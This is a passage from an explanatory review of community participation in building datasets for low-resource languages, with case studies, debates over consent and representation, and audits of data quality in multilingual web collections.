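The annotator-only role belongs at level 2, because speakers contribute data while other people plan and run the project. This ranks it above consultation, which seems odd. An elder who is consulted once and persuades a team to leave sacred songs out of a dataset has influenced it more than a hundred people reading sentences from a script have. The four dimensions are more useful than the five levels here, because they show which kind of influence each person had.

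### Masakhane and translation for African languages

Masakhane began because people wanted translation for their own languages. It found its first members at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school, and others through meetups, universities, Twitter and the press. Anyone could join, with or without a degree, and nobody had a fixed role. Someone might join hoping to translate school materials into their language, learn to train a translation model, and then have a much better idea of which texts to collect.

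To make this possible, members wrote tutorials for training a small model on Google Colab, which provides computing power through a web browser. Experienced researchers from other continents could also join. They mentored newcomers to the field and learned from African members about the languages and the places where people speak them. Members met weekly by video, voted on the agendas, and posted notes publicly so that anyone who missed a meeting could keep up.

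Within about a year, Masakhane had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. In a voluntary survey in February 2020, 86.5% of respondents answered positively when asked whether the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. People who had found nobody may have been less likely to respond, but more than ten participants also went on to publish workshop papers, which this bias is less likely to explain.

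Masakhane's main technical result was 46 benchmarks, each published with a trained model so that others could reproduce its score. Most were for translation from English into a total of 39 African languages. Thirty-three participants chose the language pairs by contributing the ones they valued most. XTREME, by comparison, was limited to languages that already had enough data. Sixteen of Masakhane's target languages were "left-behinds", the lowest category in a common ranking of languages by available data.

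Members also started their own datasets. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. In South Africa, a translator at the parliament worked with a developer to extract parliamentary texts that were officially public but accessible only through internal tools.

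For most of the benchmarks, though, members trained their models on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts that later went offline after a copyright complaint. Members could choose the languages, but for many of those languages they had to use whatever text a missionary organisation had produced, and they had no control over whether it stayed available.

### Vavanagi, a platform that Hula speakers built

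Hula, also called Vula'a, has about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. In the language group of a WhatsApp community for Hula speakers, members were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. That would require a collection of Hula sentences with English translations, and none existed. A member with a technical background, though not a web developer, used AI coding assistants to build a website for collecting them. The technology cost less than 20 US dollars, including the web address.

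An administrator uploads English sentences, and translators write Hula versions. Reviewers then check that each translation is clear, culturally appropriate and consistent with the others, and leave comments on any problems so that someone can revise it. The reviewers are the administrators of the WhatsApp language group, so the project used an existing structure instead of creating a new committee. It later added voice recording, partly because some elders were not comfortable writing Hula.

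Seventy-seven translators and four reviewers had produced 12,124 sentence pairs by early 2026. The translators finished the first batch of 2,000 sentences in two weeks and a second batch of 1,500 in three days. Reviewers approved 91% of the sentences after one translation. Olewale and colleagues take this as a sign that translators and reviewers agree on quality. The shortness of the sentences, which have a median of eight words, may also contribute to the high approval rate.

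Hula speakers also provide the money. People in the cities, who tend to have more disposable income and use Hula less, each give between 10 and 100 kina to a prize pool. Translators in the village, who do most of the work, earn 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, which thirteen people giving the maximum could cover. The average translator would get about 16 kina, so the payment is largely a token of thanks.

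Olewale and colleagues place Vavanagi on level 5, and they believe it is the first language technology project of its kind led by a community this small. They also designed the scale and scored their own project on it. The facts support a high score, since speakers had the idea, built the site and raised the prize money. Outsiders clearly don't control the data, but it is less clear how 10,000 Hula speakers do. The project keeps its data in Firebase, a commercial cloud service owned by Google, and a single administrator chooses the English sentences and exports the results. Olewale and colleagues do not describe a procedure for deciding who may use the collection.

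### The Puno Quechua speech corpus

About 465,000 people in southern Peru speak Puno Quechua. Most of them cannot read or write it because schools there teach almost entirely in Spanish, so a text chatbot in Quechua is of little use to them. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente et al., 2026) describes a project to collect recordings for speech recognition. The researchers, who work at universities in Britain, the United States and France, divided the project into four phases.

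In the planning phase, the team formed partnerships with a university in Puno and the local community Illariy Ch'aska, and assessed what people needed. In the preparation phase, they wrote sentences and questions about farming, healthcare and technology, and translated the interface of Common Voice, Mozilla's platform for donating speech, into Puno Quechua. The collection phase ran through January and February 2026. Volunteers could read aloud, speak freely, listen or write, depending on their skills, and community members led the checking of the recordings. In the deployment phase, the team released the data and gave participants certificates and vouchers.

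Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the whole campaign. The corpus has 66 hours of speech, which Huaman and colleagues believe is the most for any single variety of Quechua. People transcribed and validated 36 of those hours. The other 30 were spontaneous speech, which is closest to how people actually talk but was hardest for the community to check. Few speakers could transcribe it, so a speech recognition model from Meta did.

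The project released the corpus under CC0, which waives the makers' rights so that anyone may use the data for any purpose. The team made this choice during preparation, before most volunteers joined. Volunteers who objected to companies using the recordings could decline to record but could not change the terms. Huaman and colleagues do not say whether Illariy Ch'aska helped to choose CC0. If it did, a local group took part in the project's most lasting decision. If not, the volunteers and their community had plenty of influence over the recordings but none over how they were used afterwards.

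### Google's WAXAL programme

Speakers started Vavanagi with almost no money. Programmes started by large companies are at the other extreme. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) documents one of the biggest, a speech dataset for 27 African languages that Google Research made with universities and companies in Africa between 2021 and 2024. It contains more than 14,100 hours of people describing pictures, about 2,340 of them transcribed, and a smaller set of studio recordings for building synthetic voices.

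Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana, the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda and two other partners each led the collection for their own set of languages. Google provided technical support and guidance. Participants consented to the release of their recordings, and the local experts who transcribed them earned well above the average local hourly rate. Diack and colleagues call the arrangement a community-owned partnership in which, as a foundational principle, the partners "retained full ownership" of the data.

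*WAXAL*, an announcement on Google's research blog, gives more detail about who decided what (Siyavora and Diack, 2026). Google Research's team set out to address the shortage of African speech data, and its experts guided the partners on how to collect it. The partners used a shared method, and at least some of the pictures came from Open Images, a Google dataset. Local people had more freedom in the studio recordings. They worked in pairs to write their own scripts of 10,000 to 20,000 words, and some used project money to build recording booths.

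Partners were expected, and perhaps required, to make the data they owned openly available. Siyavora and Diack write that partners keep ownership "toward the shared commitment to make all datasets openly available". WAXAL is now on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, under Google's account, and anyone may use it if they give credit. The partners have benefited from it and have published their own studies, including a 5,000-hour collection for five Ghanaian languages and a guide to recording people with speech impairments. But ownership gives them little control over the data, because everyone can already use it.

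It also matters who owns the data. A university in Accra is much closer to Ewe speakers than Google is, and many of its staff may speak Ewe, but it is still a university rather than the community itself. Diack and colleagues write that WAXAL was built "by and for the community it serves", but "by" is true mainly of the partner institutions. Most of the 5,021 people whose transcribed speech is in the dataset only described some pictures.

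Meta has taken a more distant role. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), its paper on speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, the company funded several projects that others led. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria led one of these, African Next Voices. Another was a Mozilla fund that helped over 170 new language communities join Common Voice. The paper describes speakers as central to this work, which may well be true, but a funder's description is weak evidence of how much power speakers had in projects it didn't run.

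### Do the four dimensions rise together?

The table below scores LORELEI and the four newer projects on the dimensions that Olewale and colleagues propose. "Speakers" includes organisations that speakers run.

| Project | Who started it | Who designed it | Who ran it | Who governs the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORELEI | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders |
| WAXAL | Outsiders | Mostly outsiders | Local institutions | Shared, with open release agreed |
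| Puno Quechua | Shared | Shared | Shared | Unclear |
| Masakhane | Speakers | Speakers | Speakers | Mixed |
| Vavanagi | Speakers | Speakers | Speakers | Speakers |

Some of these scores are debatable. LORELEI's speakers did more than label data, but the Linguistic Data Consortium directed them. Initiative counts as shared for Puno Quechua because the team formed local partnerships during planning, though a stricter scorer might ask who had the idea before the partners joined. The scale also separates researchers from speakers, but in Masakhane they were often the same people. Masakhane's governance is scored as mixed because members controlled the datasets they made themselves but not JW300.

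Olewale and colleagues write that the dimensions "tend to stack". They argue that a project started by outsiders is more likely to be designed by outsiders, and that outside design tends to go with outside control of the daily work. Their evidence, a table of seven projects that they selected and scored themselves, broadly fits the claim. Outsiders are in charge on all four dimensions in two of the projects, for Aromanian and Khinalug, and the community is in charge on all four in Vavanagi.

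In a project for Meher and Woirata, two languages of Indonesia, outsiders supplied the idea and the design, speakers led the daily work, and the two sides shared control of the data. In a project for Tsuut'ina, a language of western Canada, outsiders had the idea and shared everything else with speakers. Speakers therefore had more influence over the design in the Tsuut'ina project, but less over the daily work. This difference isn't visible in the single level given to each project, which is 4 for Tsuut'ina and 3 for Meher and Woirata.

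The table also shows a pattern that Olewale and colleagues do not discuss. Apart from Vavanagi, three projects have the community fully in charge of something, and in all three it is the daily work. WAXAL fits this pattern too. This is probably because the daily work is the easiest thing for an outside organisation to hand over. Local people can usually find speakers and check recordings better and more cheaply than outsiders can. If the organisation handed over the design, however, it might get a different dataset from the one it wanted, and if it handed over the data, it might get none at all.

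So the dimensions probably rise together across the range from LORELEI to Vavanagi. In the middle, where many projects are, they often don't, and who ran a project is a poor guide to who controls the data. Seven hand-picked projects and five more scores are not enough to show how common each combination is.

### Participation-washing

A project can look participatory even when its organisers hand over the work but keep the decisions. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues call the misleading use of this appearance "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that all three need more honesty. They say organisers should recognise participation as work, fit consultation to the place where it happens, and claim to be doing justice only if their commitment is genuine and long-term.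 They also propose a public database of participation failures for others to learn from.

Later writers have stressed different parts of the charge. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) discusses people who become data points in training sets and get little or nothing back. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) describe the worry as one about consent, since a participatory process can make an undemocratic decision look democratic. They reviewed 37 participatory AI projects and found that researchers usually did the recruiting. The people with the most power in a project therefore often choose whom they hear from, though this does not prove that anything was wrong.

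Birhane and colleagues trace the problem back to colonial rule. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs, whose involvement made the system look legitimate while the administrators kept control. Birhane and colleagues also see a risk for projects that are participatory by any standard, such as Masakhane, whose members share their work openly. A company could use this work to improve its products, give nothing back and end up as the accepted authority on African languages. The members' real influence inside Masakhane would not prevent this.

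A defender of WAXAL or the Puno Quechua project could reply that if every limit on participants' power counts as participation-washing, then almost every project except Vavanagi is guilty of it, and the term no longer separates bad projects from ordinary ones. Partial involvement can also be worth having. Arnstein herself called informing and consulting people legitimate steps towards full participation, and Birhane and colleagues accept that customers and a company can both gain when customers help improve a product. Some organisers have little room to offer more. The researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed were limited by the conditions they worked under as well as by their own goals.

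This reply is right about the limits of the term, since participation-washing involves a claim as well as a lack of influence. LORELEI gave speakers very little power, but its organisers did not advertise it as a community project, so they can be criticised for the arrangement but not for misrepresenting it. The phrase "community-owned partnership" promises much more, and it is fair to hold WAXAL to it. A company that says "we paid local universities to collect speech, using our method, and agreed that everyone could use it" would be describing something useful and could not be accused of participation-washing.

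Involvement is better judged by which decisions people influence than by how long they take part. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, associate participation-washing with temporary engagement in place of a lasting commitment. Long relationships do tend to build trust, but a committee that meets twice and can stop a release has more influence than somebody who labels sentences for ten years without deciding anything. In one of their own examples, researchers who stutter started StammerTalk, a project to record stuttered speech. The core team designed it without the other speakers, but community members then pressed for the public release of the data.

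### A test for real influence

One practical test is whether participants changed a decision. Applying it requires knowing what the organisers intended beforehand, what participants told them, and what the organisers did next. Arnstein gives an example from Denver. Because local shopkeepers were overcharging poor residents, planners there assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents pointed out that these shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions. This was only consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but it changed the programme's purpose.

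Some projects in this section meet the test more clearly than others. Masakhane passes easily, because 33 participants determined which languages got a benchmark. In Puno, the researchers assessed the community's needs and then asked about farming, healthcare and technology. A team that had never spoken to anyone in Puno might also have picked these sensible topics, and Huaman and colleagues do not report what the assessment changed. For WAXAL, the clearest signs of the partners' own initiative are the studies they published with the data. It is hard to tell whether a partner could have accepted Google's support and then kept its recordings private, which would help show what ownership meant.

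It also matters how important the decision is. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes how developers adapted a speech recogniser to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, using African Next Voices recordings. Kikuyu reviewers helped them tell corrupted characters from genuine accent marks. A Kalenjin reviewer confirmed that tags such as "[pause]" in the transcripts were annotators' notes rather than spoken words. The reviewers' fluency prevented real mistakes, but the paper says that such review is no substitute for community governance.

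A good project can also fail the test. If speakers and organisers agreed from the start, no decision will have been reversed, and in Vavanagi there was no outside plan to reverse. In such cases it helps to ask who could have said no. Birhane and colleagues suggest that people planning a project ask whether participants can challenge the existence of the tool or only improve it, whether they can reopen decisions from an earlier phase, and whether the organisers would collect the data again if participants objected to how it was collected.

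These questions also distinguish influence from power. The Denver planners listened to residents, but nothing in Arnstein's account suggests that the residents could have forced them to, so the residents depended on the planners' goodwill. A changed decision shows that participants had influence on one occasion. Evidence of power would be a rule, such as a veto or a majority of seats, that would have let participants prevail even if the organisers had disagreed.

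Such rules are easiest to win before a programme has decided everything else. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Google, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in underrepresented languages. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that it aims to reach more than three billion people in five years. The partners had agreed on that target but were still working out how to govern the coalition.

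## Who may speak for a language community

Anyone who accepts the ethical argument for giving speakers a say still has to decide which speakers, because a veto or a seat on a governing board has to belong to particular people. A language community includes everyone who speaks the language or claims it as their heritage. Its members differ in dialect, class, age and religion, and some have moved away. Even those who share a cause may disagree, as the activists who labelled online abuse for the Indian project Uli did.

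The answer a community gives can depend on which members are asked. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Zoquipan, the first author's community in the Mexican state of Nayarit. Christians' use of a Bible translated by the missionary organisation SIL set off a conflict within the community. A translator who had asked only the Christians would have heard that Zoquipan wanted the book.

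### The people a project might ask

| Representative | Why a project might ask them | Whom they tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Elected or traditional authorities | They have a recognised way of reaching decisions | Emigrants, people in other towns, and often women, the young and religious minorities |
| Language institutes | They know the grammar, the spelling and the existing collections | Speakers of low-status dialects and people who do not write |
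| Volunteer networks | They are keen and easy to find | People without spare time or internet access, and people who dislike the idea |
| Individual contributors | They know their own speech and can consent to its use | Everyone else |
| Researchers who are native speakers | They understand both the language and the technology | Speakers with little schooling, and critics of the research |

Of the people in the table, only authorities can normally give collective consent, which is permission given through a community's own procedures. More than 400 of the 570 municipalities in the Mexican state of Oaxaca choose their leaders by Indigenous custom, usually in an assembly. If a project asks an assembly for consent, most of the town will recognise the answer. But some of these assemblies long excluded women, and none can decide for the next town, where people may speak the same language.

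Many language communities have no organisation that can speak for them. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, a set of guidelines for building dialect datasets, notes that some dialects have organised advocacy groups, while for others a project must find representative speakers through fieldwork. In the second case, the researchers choose the people who are supposed to hold them to account. Consulting a language institute avoids this problem, but many institutes exist to promote a standard spelling, so they are poor judges of whether a dataset should use one.

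Researchers who speak the language can explain the technology to other speakers, but there are few of them. Marivate describes concern that annotating benchmarks had fallen to a small pool of multilingual academics. Unlike a farmer or a nurse, these academics also need datasets for their careers, which gives them a reason to agree to dataset projects.

Smart and colleagues observe that projects often recruit trusted members of a community to represent the rest. Trust helps, but people usually trust someone to do a specific thing. For example, parents who trust a schoolteacher with their children may not have authorised her to license their voices.

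### Speakers who are easy to reach

Most dataset projects recruit at least partly online, which favours certain speakers. According to Smart and colleagues, internet access follows existing social hierarchies: men, city dwellers and people with more education and income have more of it. Zaghouani warns that dialect collections drawn from social media can over-represent young and urban speakers for similar reasons. Bondre, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, writes that participatory projects are often dominated by educated people who are comfortable with technology, while claiming to represent everyone.

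*AfriBED* (2026) is a Zambian speech dataset for measuring bias in speech recognition. Its makers emailed a questionnaire to computing students at the University of Zambia, chosen because they were easy to reach, and 359 replied. About 45% named Nyanja as a first or second language and 41% named Bemba. No other language had enough speakers among the students. The makers could record only two attributes of each speaker, gender and whether they were a native speaker. A recogniser could do well on these students' recordings and still work badly for elderly farmers.

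Emigrants are easy to reach for the same reasons. They often have better internet access than people at home, and may feel the loss of the language more keenly. Many projects do not report where their volunteers live, so it is hard to say how over-represented emigrants are. They may also want different things from people at home. Someone in London may want an app that teaches Igbo to her grandchildren, while her cousin in Enugu, who speaks it all day, would rather have a phone he can talk to in Igbo. Both belong to the language community, but only the cousin depends on technology that works in Igbo for everyday tasks.

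### What speakers have told researchers they want

Surveys seem to let researchers bypass representatives by asking speakers directly. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) surveyed 37 speakers of Creoles, languages that grew out of contact between several others, and talked to experts. They found that interest in language technology depended largely on how well people spoke the local high-status language. Few Haitians speak French, and demand for tools in Haitian Creole was high. Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin, nearly all of whom also speak English well, struggled to think of a use for tools in Pidgin. Haitian speakers mostly welcomed spellcheckers, but Nigerian Pidgin speakers did not want software to constrain how they wrote.

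Lent and colleagues recruited respondents on Twitter and Reddit. Thirty-five people answered in English and two in French, so, as they acknowledge, anyone who spoke only a Creole was excluded. This is a serious gap because *Kreyòl-MT* (2024), a project on translation for Creole languages, identifies these people as the main potential beneficiaries. Many of them have limited literacy and might need spoken translation rather than text. The project also reports considerable disagreement within Creole-speaking communities about whether translation software is desirable.

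Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) ran a larger survey, *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, and analysed answers from 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. They kept the questionnaire online for three weeks in 2023 and shared it through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies. Of the respondents, 71% thought a voice assistant that understood their dialect would be useful. Only 25% wanted a spellchecker, and 59% opposed one. Several explained that they wanted to write exactly as people in their area speak. Low German speakers were more favourable to spellcheckers than other respondents in Germany and Austria, and Swiss speakers were less so.

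Because activists might be unusually enthusiastic, Blaschke and colleagues compared the 115 respondents who worked to preserve their dialect with the 212 who did not. The activists were more in favour of most tools, including translation and search. Leaving the activists out barely changed which tools were most popular, but it would lower the estimate of how much people wanted those tools. A project that asks activists may therefore learn which tool to build first but overestimate how many people will use it.

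Mager and colleagues surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from 12 Indigenous peoples of the Americas, whom they found through project websites, social media and existing contacts. Most had a positive view of machine translation for their languages but wanted researchers to work closely with the community. One wrote that nobody has the right to restrict the spread of the language, and 17 (77%) said their community had no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders. The other five reported restrictions or did not choose that answer, and Mager and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume permission by default.

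The largest of these surveys, *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025), collected 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 of Indonesia's more than 700 languages. On a scale of importance from 0 to 1, search came first at 0.86, followed by translation at 0.77, and digital assistants came last at 0.66. Even within Javanese, speakers of the Pandhalungan dialect cared more about assistants and less about translation than speakers of two other dialects.

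The 196 speakers of threatened languages rated every tool above the overall average. The 17 speakers of moribund languages, which are even closer to disappearing, rated translation 21% below that average and grammar checkers 35% below. Seventeen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a national average hides the doubts of the people whose languages are most at risk.

Al Kautsar and colleagues distributed the questionnaire through their professional networks, including teachers, university staff and journalists. About 83% of respondents were in the undergraduate or graduate category, far above the share of Indonesian adults with higher education, and nearly all used a computer or phone regularly. This sample probably made demand look higher than it is, because people who did not know a tool tended to rate it lower. For example, the 188 respondents unfamiliar with speech-to-text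 rated it 17% less important than respondents did overall.

Researchers can reduce some of these barriers. *Nothing about us without us* (2025) surveyed Deaf and hard-of-hearing people about sign language technology. It offered the survey in ten written versions and, after early feedback, simplified the consent form for people less comfortable with written language. But a written questionnaire still favours signers who read well.

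### How far a survey can stand for a community

None of these samples can show what most speakers want, and size is only part of the reason. If the 22 people in Mager and colleagues' survey had been a random sample from one population, the true figure behind their 77% could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 90%. A random sample of 327, the size of the German one, would usually be accurate to within five or six percentage points. But no formula can correct for people who never saw the questionnaire, and the 22 came from 12 peoples rather than a single population. Mager and colleagues say that their respondents do not represent their nations, and Blaschke and colleagues describe theirs as a convenience sample.

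Small surveys are much better at disproving claims of unanimity than at measuring how common a view is. If two or three Nigerian Pidgin speakers object to spellcheckers, a developer cannot assume that everyone wants one. Their reasons may also help improve the design, even if few people share them.

A survey also cannot replace consent. People who say a translation app would be useful have not agreed to a particular company, licence or use of their recordings. Blaschke and colleagues also point out that their scale, which ran from "not useful" to "useful", was ambiguous. Someone who chose "not useful" might have found the tool boring or thought it would damage the dialect.

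### Windows in Mapudungun

In October 2006 Microsoft launched a version of Windows in Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people of Chile and Argentina. The company had worked on it with Chilean officials and Mapudungun speakers, but some Mapuche leaders objected that nobody had asked their permission. In November, Reuters reported that they had accused Microsoft of intellectual piracy in a letter to Bill Gates and had gone to court. One of them, Aucán Huilcamán, complained that the company and Chile's education ministry had set up a committee without Mapuche consent or participation.

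The stronger complaint against Microsoft is about how it got approval for the translation. The ministry answered to an electorate in which the Mapuche were a small minority, so its approval could not count as theirs. The speakers who worked on the translation could judge whether a menu made sense in Mapudungun, but fluency did not authorise them to agree on behalf of other Mapuche. The complaint that Microsoft took property is weak, because nobody owns the ordinary words of a language.

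It is less obvious whom Microsoft should have asked. The Mapuche have traditionally had no central government, and each *lonko*, or chief, leads a local community. Huilcamán led one of several organisations. Chile's 2002 census counted about 600,000 Mapuche, many of whom did not speak Mapudungun but could reasonably care what happened to it. No single person, including any of the leaders who went to court, could have given permission on behalf of all of them.

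The choice of spelling was the best reason for people outside the project to want a say. Mapudungun has several alphabets, whose supporters have argued over which should become the standard, and Windows had to use one of them. An alphabet used on school computers gains an advantage over the others, even among people who never use the software.

The leaders, other Mapuche organisations and ordinary speakers therefore all had a good claim to be heard before the work began. The leaders' claim to stop the release was much weaker, because anyone who disliked the Mapudungun version could keep using Windows in Spanish, while a veto would have denied it to speakers who wanted it.

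### Mexico's argument about AI models

In Mexico, Indigenous speakers have argued publicly about whether their languages should be in AI models. On 14 September 2026, Moisés Hilario López, a Mixtec mathematics engineer, addressed the Chamber of Deputies in his own language. Saldaña and Méndez (2026), in *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud*, report that he asked for public money to build living digital archives and train AI on the voices of elders. He thought the obstacle was a lack of political will rather than technology. The chamber looked half empty, and most deputies present were not paying attention.

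Other speakers doubt that this would help. AIthropology Lab's account of the debate, *A language is not an event* (October 2026), describes the views of two Ayuujk speakers from the COLMIX collective. The activist Marco Martínez rejects the belief that a language revives once an AI system learns it, because planning and passing the language on to children are what sustain it. He sees no point in including a language if its speakers do not own the code. The linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil asks whether AI is necessary at all, given the water, energy and minerals it uses, and thinks communities themselves should answer that question.

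Aguilar Gil does not reject technology. In a column for *El País*, she wrote that nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in AI if digital technologies were collective goods that everyone could use freely and fairly. Much of her disagreement with Hilario López therefore concerns who would own the resulting systems. A system that Mixtec towns controlled might satisfy both of them on this point, but her concern about water and energy would remain.

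All three are unusually prominent or well connected, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a community chose any of them to negotiate for it. Mexico's National Institute of Indigenous Languages distinguishes 81 variants of Mixtec, so Hilario López could hardly speak for every Mixtec town even if his own had chosen him.

In March 2025, 47 digital activists who together spoke more than 20 languages met in Mexico City. Global Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (2025) reports that they looked for common principles without seeking a single collective position. Participants worried about surveillance and the extraction of ancestral knowledge, but also wanted search engines, voice agents and translation tools that communities could develop without depending on large companies.

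A smaller group, fifteen activists who worked with Mayan languages, met in Chiapas in May 2026 after two online sessions on how AI works. According to Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026), they were interested in using AI to preserve the languages but questioned whether to give the models data. They agreed that it was important to allow themselves to pause, and they thought people needed to understand AI before anyone ran workshops promoting its use. They left the decision about using AI to their communities.

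Developers are already training models while this debate continues. El Economista's *Entrenan en México modelo de lenguaje con IA* (2026) reported on 6 November that AI companies were training a language model on Indigenous languages spoken in Mexico.

### Refusal as a result of participation

A participatory project has to be able to end without a dataset, because speakers who cannot refuse have no real say. Smart and colleagues argue that developers should respect communities that do not want to share data or have their language digitised. INAH's *En conferencia, debaten los retos de las lenguas indígenas* (2026), a bulletin from Mexico's anthropology institute, reports a lecture in which Manuel Mager raised the related question of communities' capacity to decide how technology uses their linguistic heritage.

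Bondre points out that refusal is difficult in practice when funding and timetables are built around a technical product. It helps if the funder pays for consultation first, accepts refusal as a legitimate outcome, and funds the dataset only if the community agrees.

Refusal can also be partial. A town might allow recordings of market conversations but not ceremonies, or let a local school use the data while keeping companies out. It might say "not yet", as the activists in Chiapas did. A pause is easier to reverse than a release, because people usually cannot recall an open dataset that others have copied.

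Waiting for a community to agree is also risky, especially if the last fluent speakers are in their eighties, because they may die before anyone records them. But elders who wish to can leave recordings in an archive that the community controls, and later generations can decide whether to use those recordings to train AI.

### Vetoes and majorities

If some speakers still want a tool and others still want no dataset, no decision will satisfy both groups. If every speaker had a veto, one person could block a dataset, and few languages would ever have one. Majority rule would let larger groups override smaller ones. The members of a large church could vote to release the ritual songs of a small group they regard as pagan, or speakers of the main dialect could impose their spelling on everyone else.

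Who decides what goes into a dataset should depend partly on the material. The people responsible for ritual songs should be able to keep them out, no matter how many others vote to include them. But a speaker who wants to donate recordings of her everyday conversations, about the price of maize for example, has a strong claim to do so, and her neighbours' disapproval alone should not be enough to stop her.

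A minority of speakers who object to a dataset sometimes has a legitimate claim to veto its release. A speech recogniser trained on volunteers also works, to some extent, on people who refused to take part, so leaving out the objectors' recordings does not protect them if the police can use the system to monitor their calls. In that case even a small minority has grounds to block the release, or at least to insist on enforceable limits on its use, because the majority would be accepting a serious risk on their behalf. An objection that AI wastes water or serves capitalism gives a minority less claim to a veto. It may be correct, but it is a view about what everyone should do, and its supporters can try to persuade the others.

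A majority can reasonably settle matters that people have to decide together, such as whether a town endorses a project, spends public money on it or lends it the town's name. But it cannot require anyone to contribute, and it cannot bind other towns. If one Mixtec town agrees and another refuses, a developer may work with the first but should not present the result as a model that "the Mixtec community" approved.

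## Quality control by people who speak the language

A fluent Mixtec speaker can usually tell whether the sentences in a dataset are Mixtec, even though she has no authority to approve the dataset on behalf of every Mixtec town. Many widely used datasets contain mistakes that a fluent reader of the language would have caught in minutes.

### Names and web pages in the wrong language

Wikidata, a free database from the foundation behind Wikipedia, stores the names of people, places and other things in hundreds of languages, and developers use it to build lists of names. When Lignos and colleagues examined it, they found 539 names listed as Tigrinya, a language with over nine million speakers that uses the Ge'ez script. Only 269 were in that script, and a native speaker told the researchers that the rest should not count. Of 25,222 names listed as Inuktitut, 429 were in the official syllabic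 script. Some Inuit also write in Latin letters, so a name in Latin letters isn't necessarily wrong. But 97% of the Inuktitut names were identical to the English ones, probably because bots had copied them.

An unusually large collection can also be a warning sign. Asturian, a language of northern Spain, has at most 450,000 speakers but had over five million names in Wikidata, more than any language except English, Dutch and Spanish.

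Web text has similar faults on a larger scale. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer and colleagues audited 205 collections, each for one language or language pair, from five large public datasets. They checked about 100 random examples from each and found no usable text in at least 15 collections. Collections for lower-resourced languages tended to be the worst. According to *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), which applies the same method to Lombard, fewer than half of the examples were correct for most language pairs in two of the datasets. Kreutzer and colleagues called it "representation washing" when a dataset is labelled as covering a language but contains little real text in it. Their categories were simple enough that even people who didn't know the language could identify some of these faults.

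Some of the bad text comes from Wikipedia, a main source of text for many small languages. In September 2025 Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that people who did not speak these languages had been filling small editions with machine translations. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated, without an audit, that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine output. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition, began by deleting almost everything in it. Developers train translation systems on Wikipedia, so bad translations there can cause those systems to produce more.

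### Newer collections

The European HPLT project, which builds large text collections from the web, asks speakers to inspect samples. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) gives results for 22 languages that its authors spoke. For most of them, 0% to 3% of the documents were in the wrong language, but this rose to 11% for Scottish Gaelic and 31% for Asturian. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 documents each. Wrong-language text was again rare, except that the Bosnian collection was mostly Serbian and the Asturian one often contained Spanish.

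These results are far better than those of the 2022 audit, but they cover only languages for which the project could find a reader. Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, was evidently not one of them. When Signoroni and Rychlý took 100 examples from the Lombard part of HPLT 3.0, a native speaker found 12 usable. With a sample of that size, the true share is probably between about 7% and 20%. Much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. NLLB, a huge translation dataset, nominally contains 8.7 million pairs of Lombard and English sentences, but only one of the 100 sampled was usable. The sample from a third collection, CulturaX, had nothing in the wrong language, but 93% of it was boilerplate, nearly all from Wikipedia stubs that bots had written about towns and railway stations.

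The underlying problem is often the program that guesses which language a page is in. Researchers usually measure such programs with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). For example, if a text contains ten names and a system marks eight phrases, six of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is about 67 out of 100.

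For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), more than eighty people labelled web text in 109 languages that they knew. GlotLID, one of the best language-identification programs, had an average F1 of 96.5 on a set of clean, translated sentences but only 68.6 on this web text. The two averages cover different sets of languages, so the drop is not exact, but a developer who had tested GlotLID only on clean sentences would have greatly overestimated how well it identifies the language of real web pages.

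### Test sets that professionals translated

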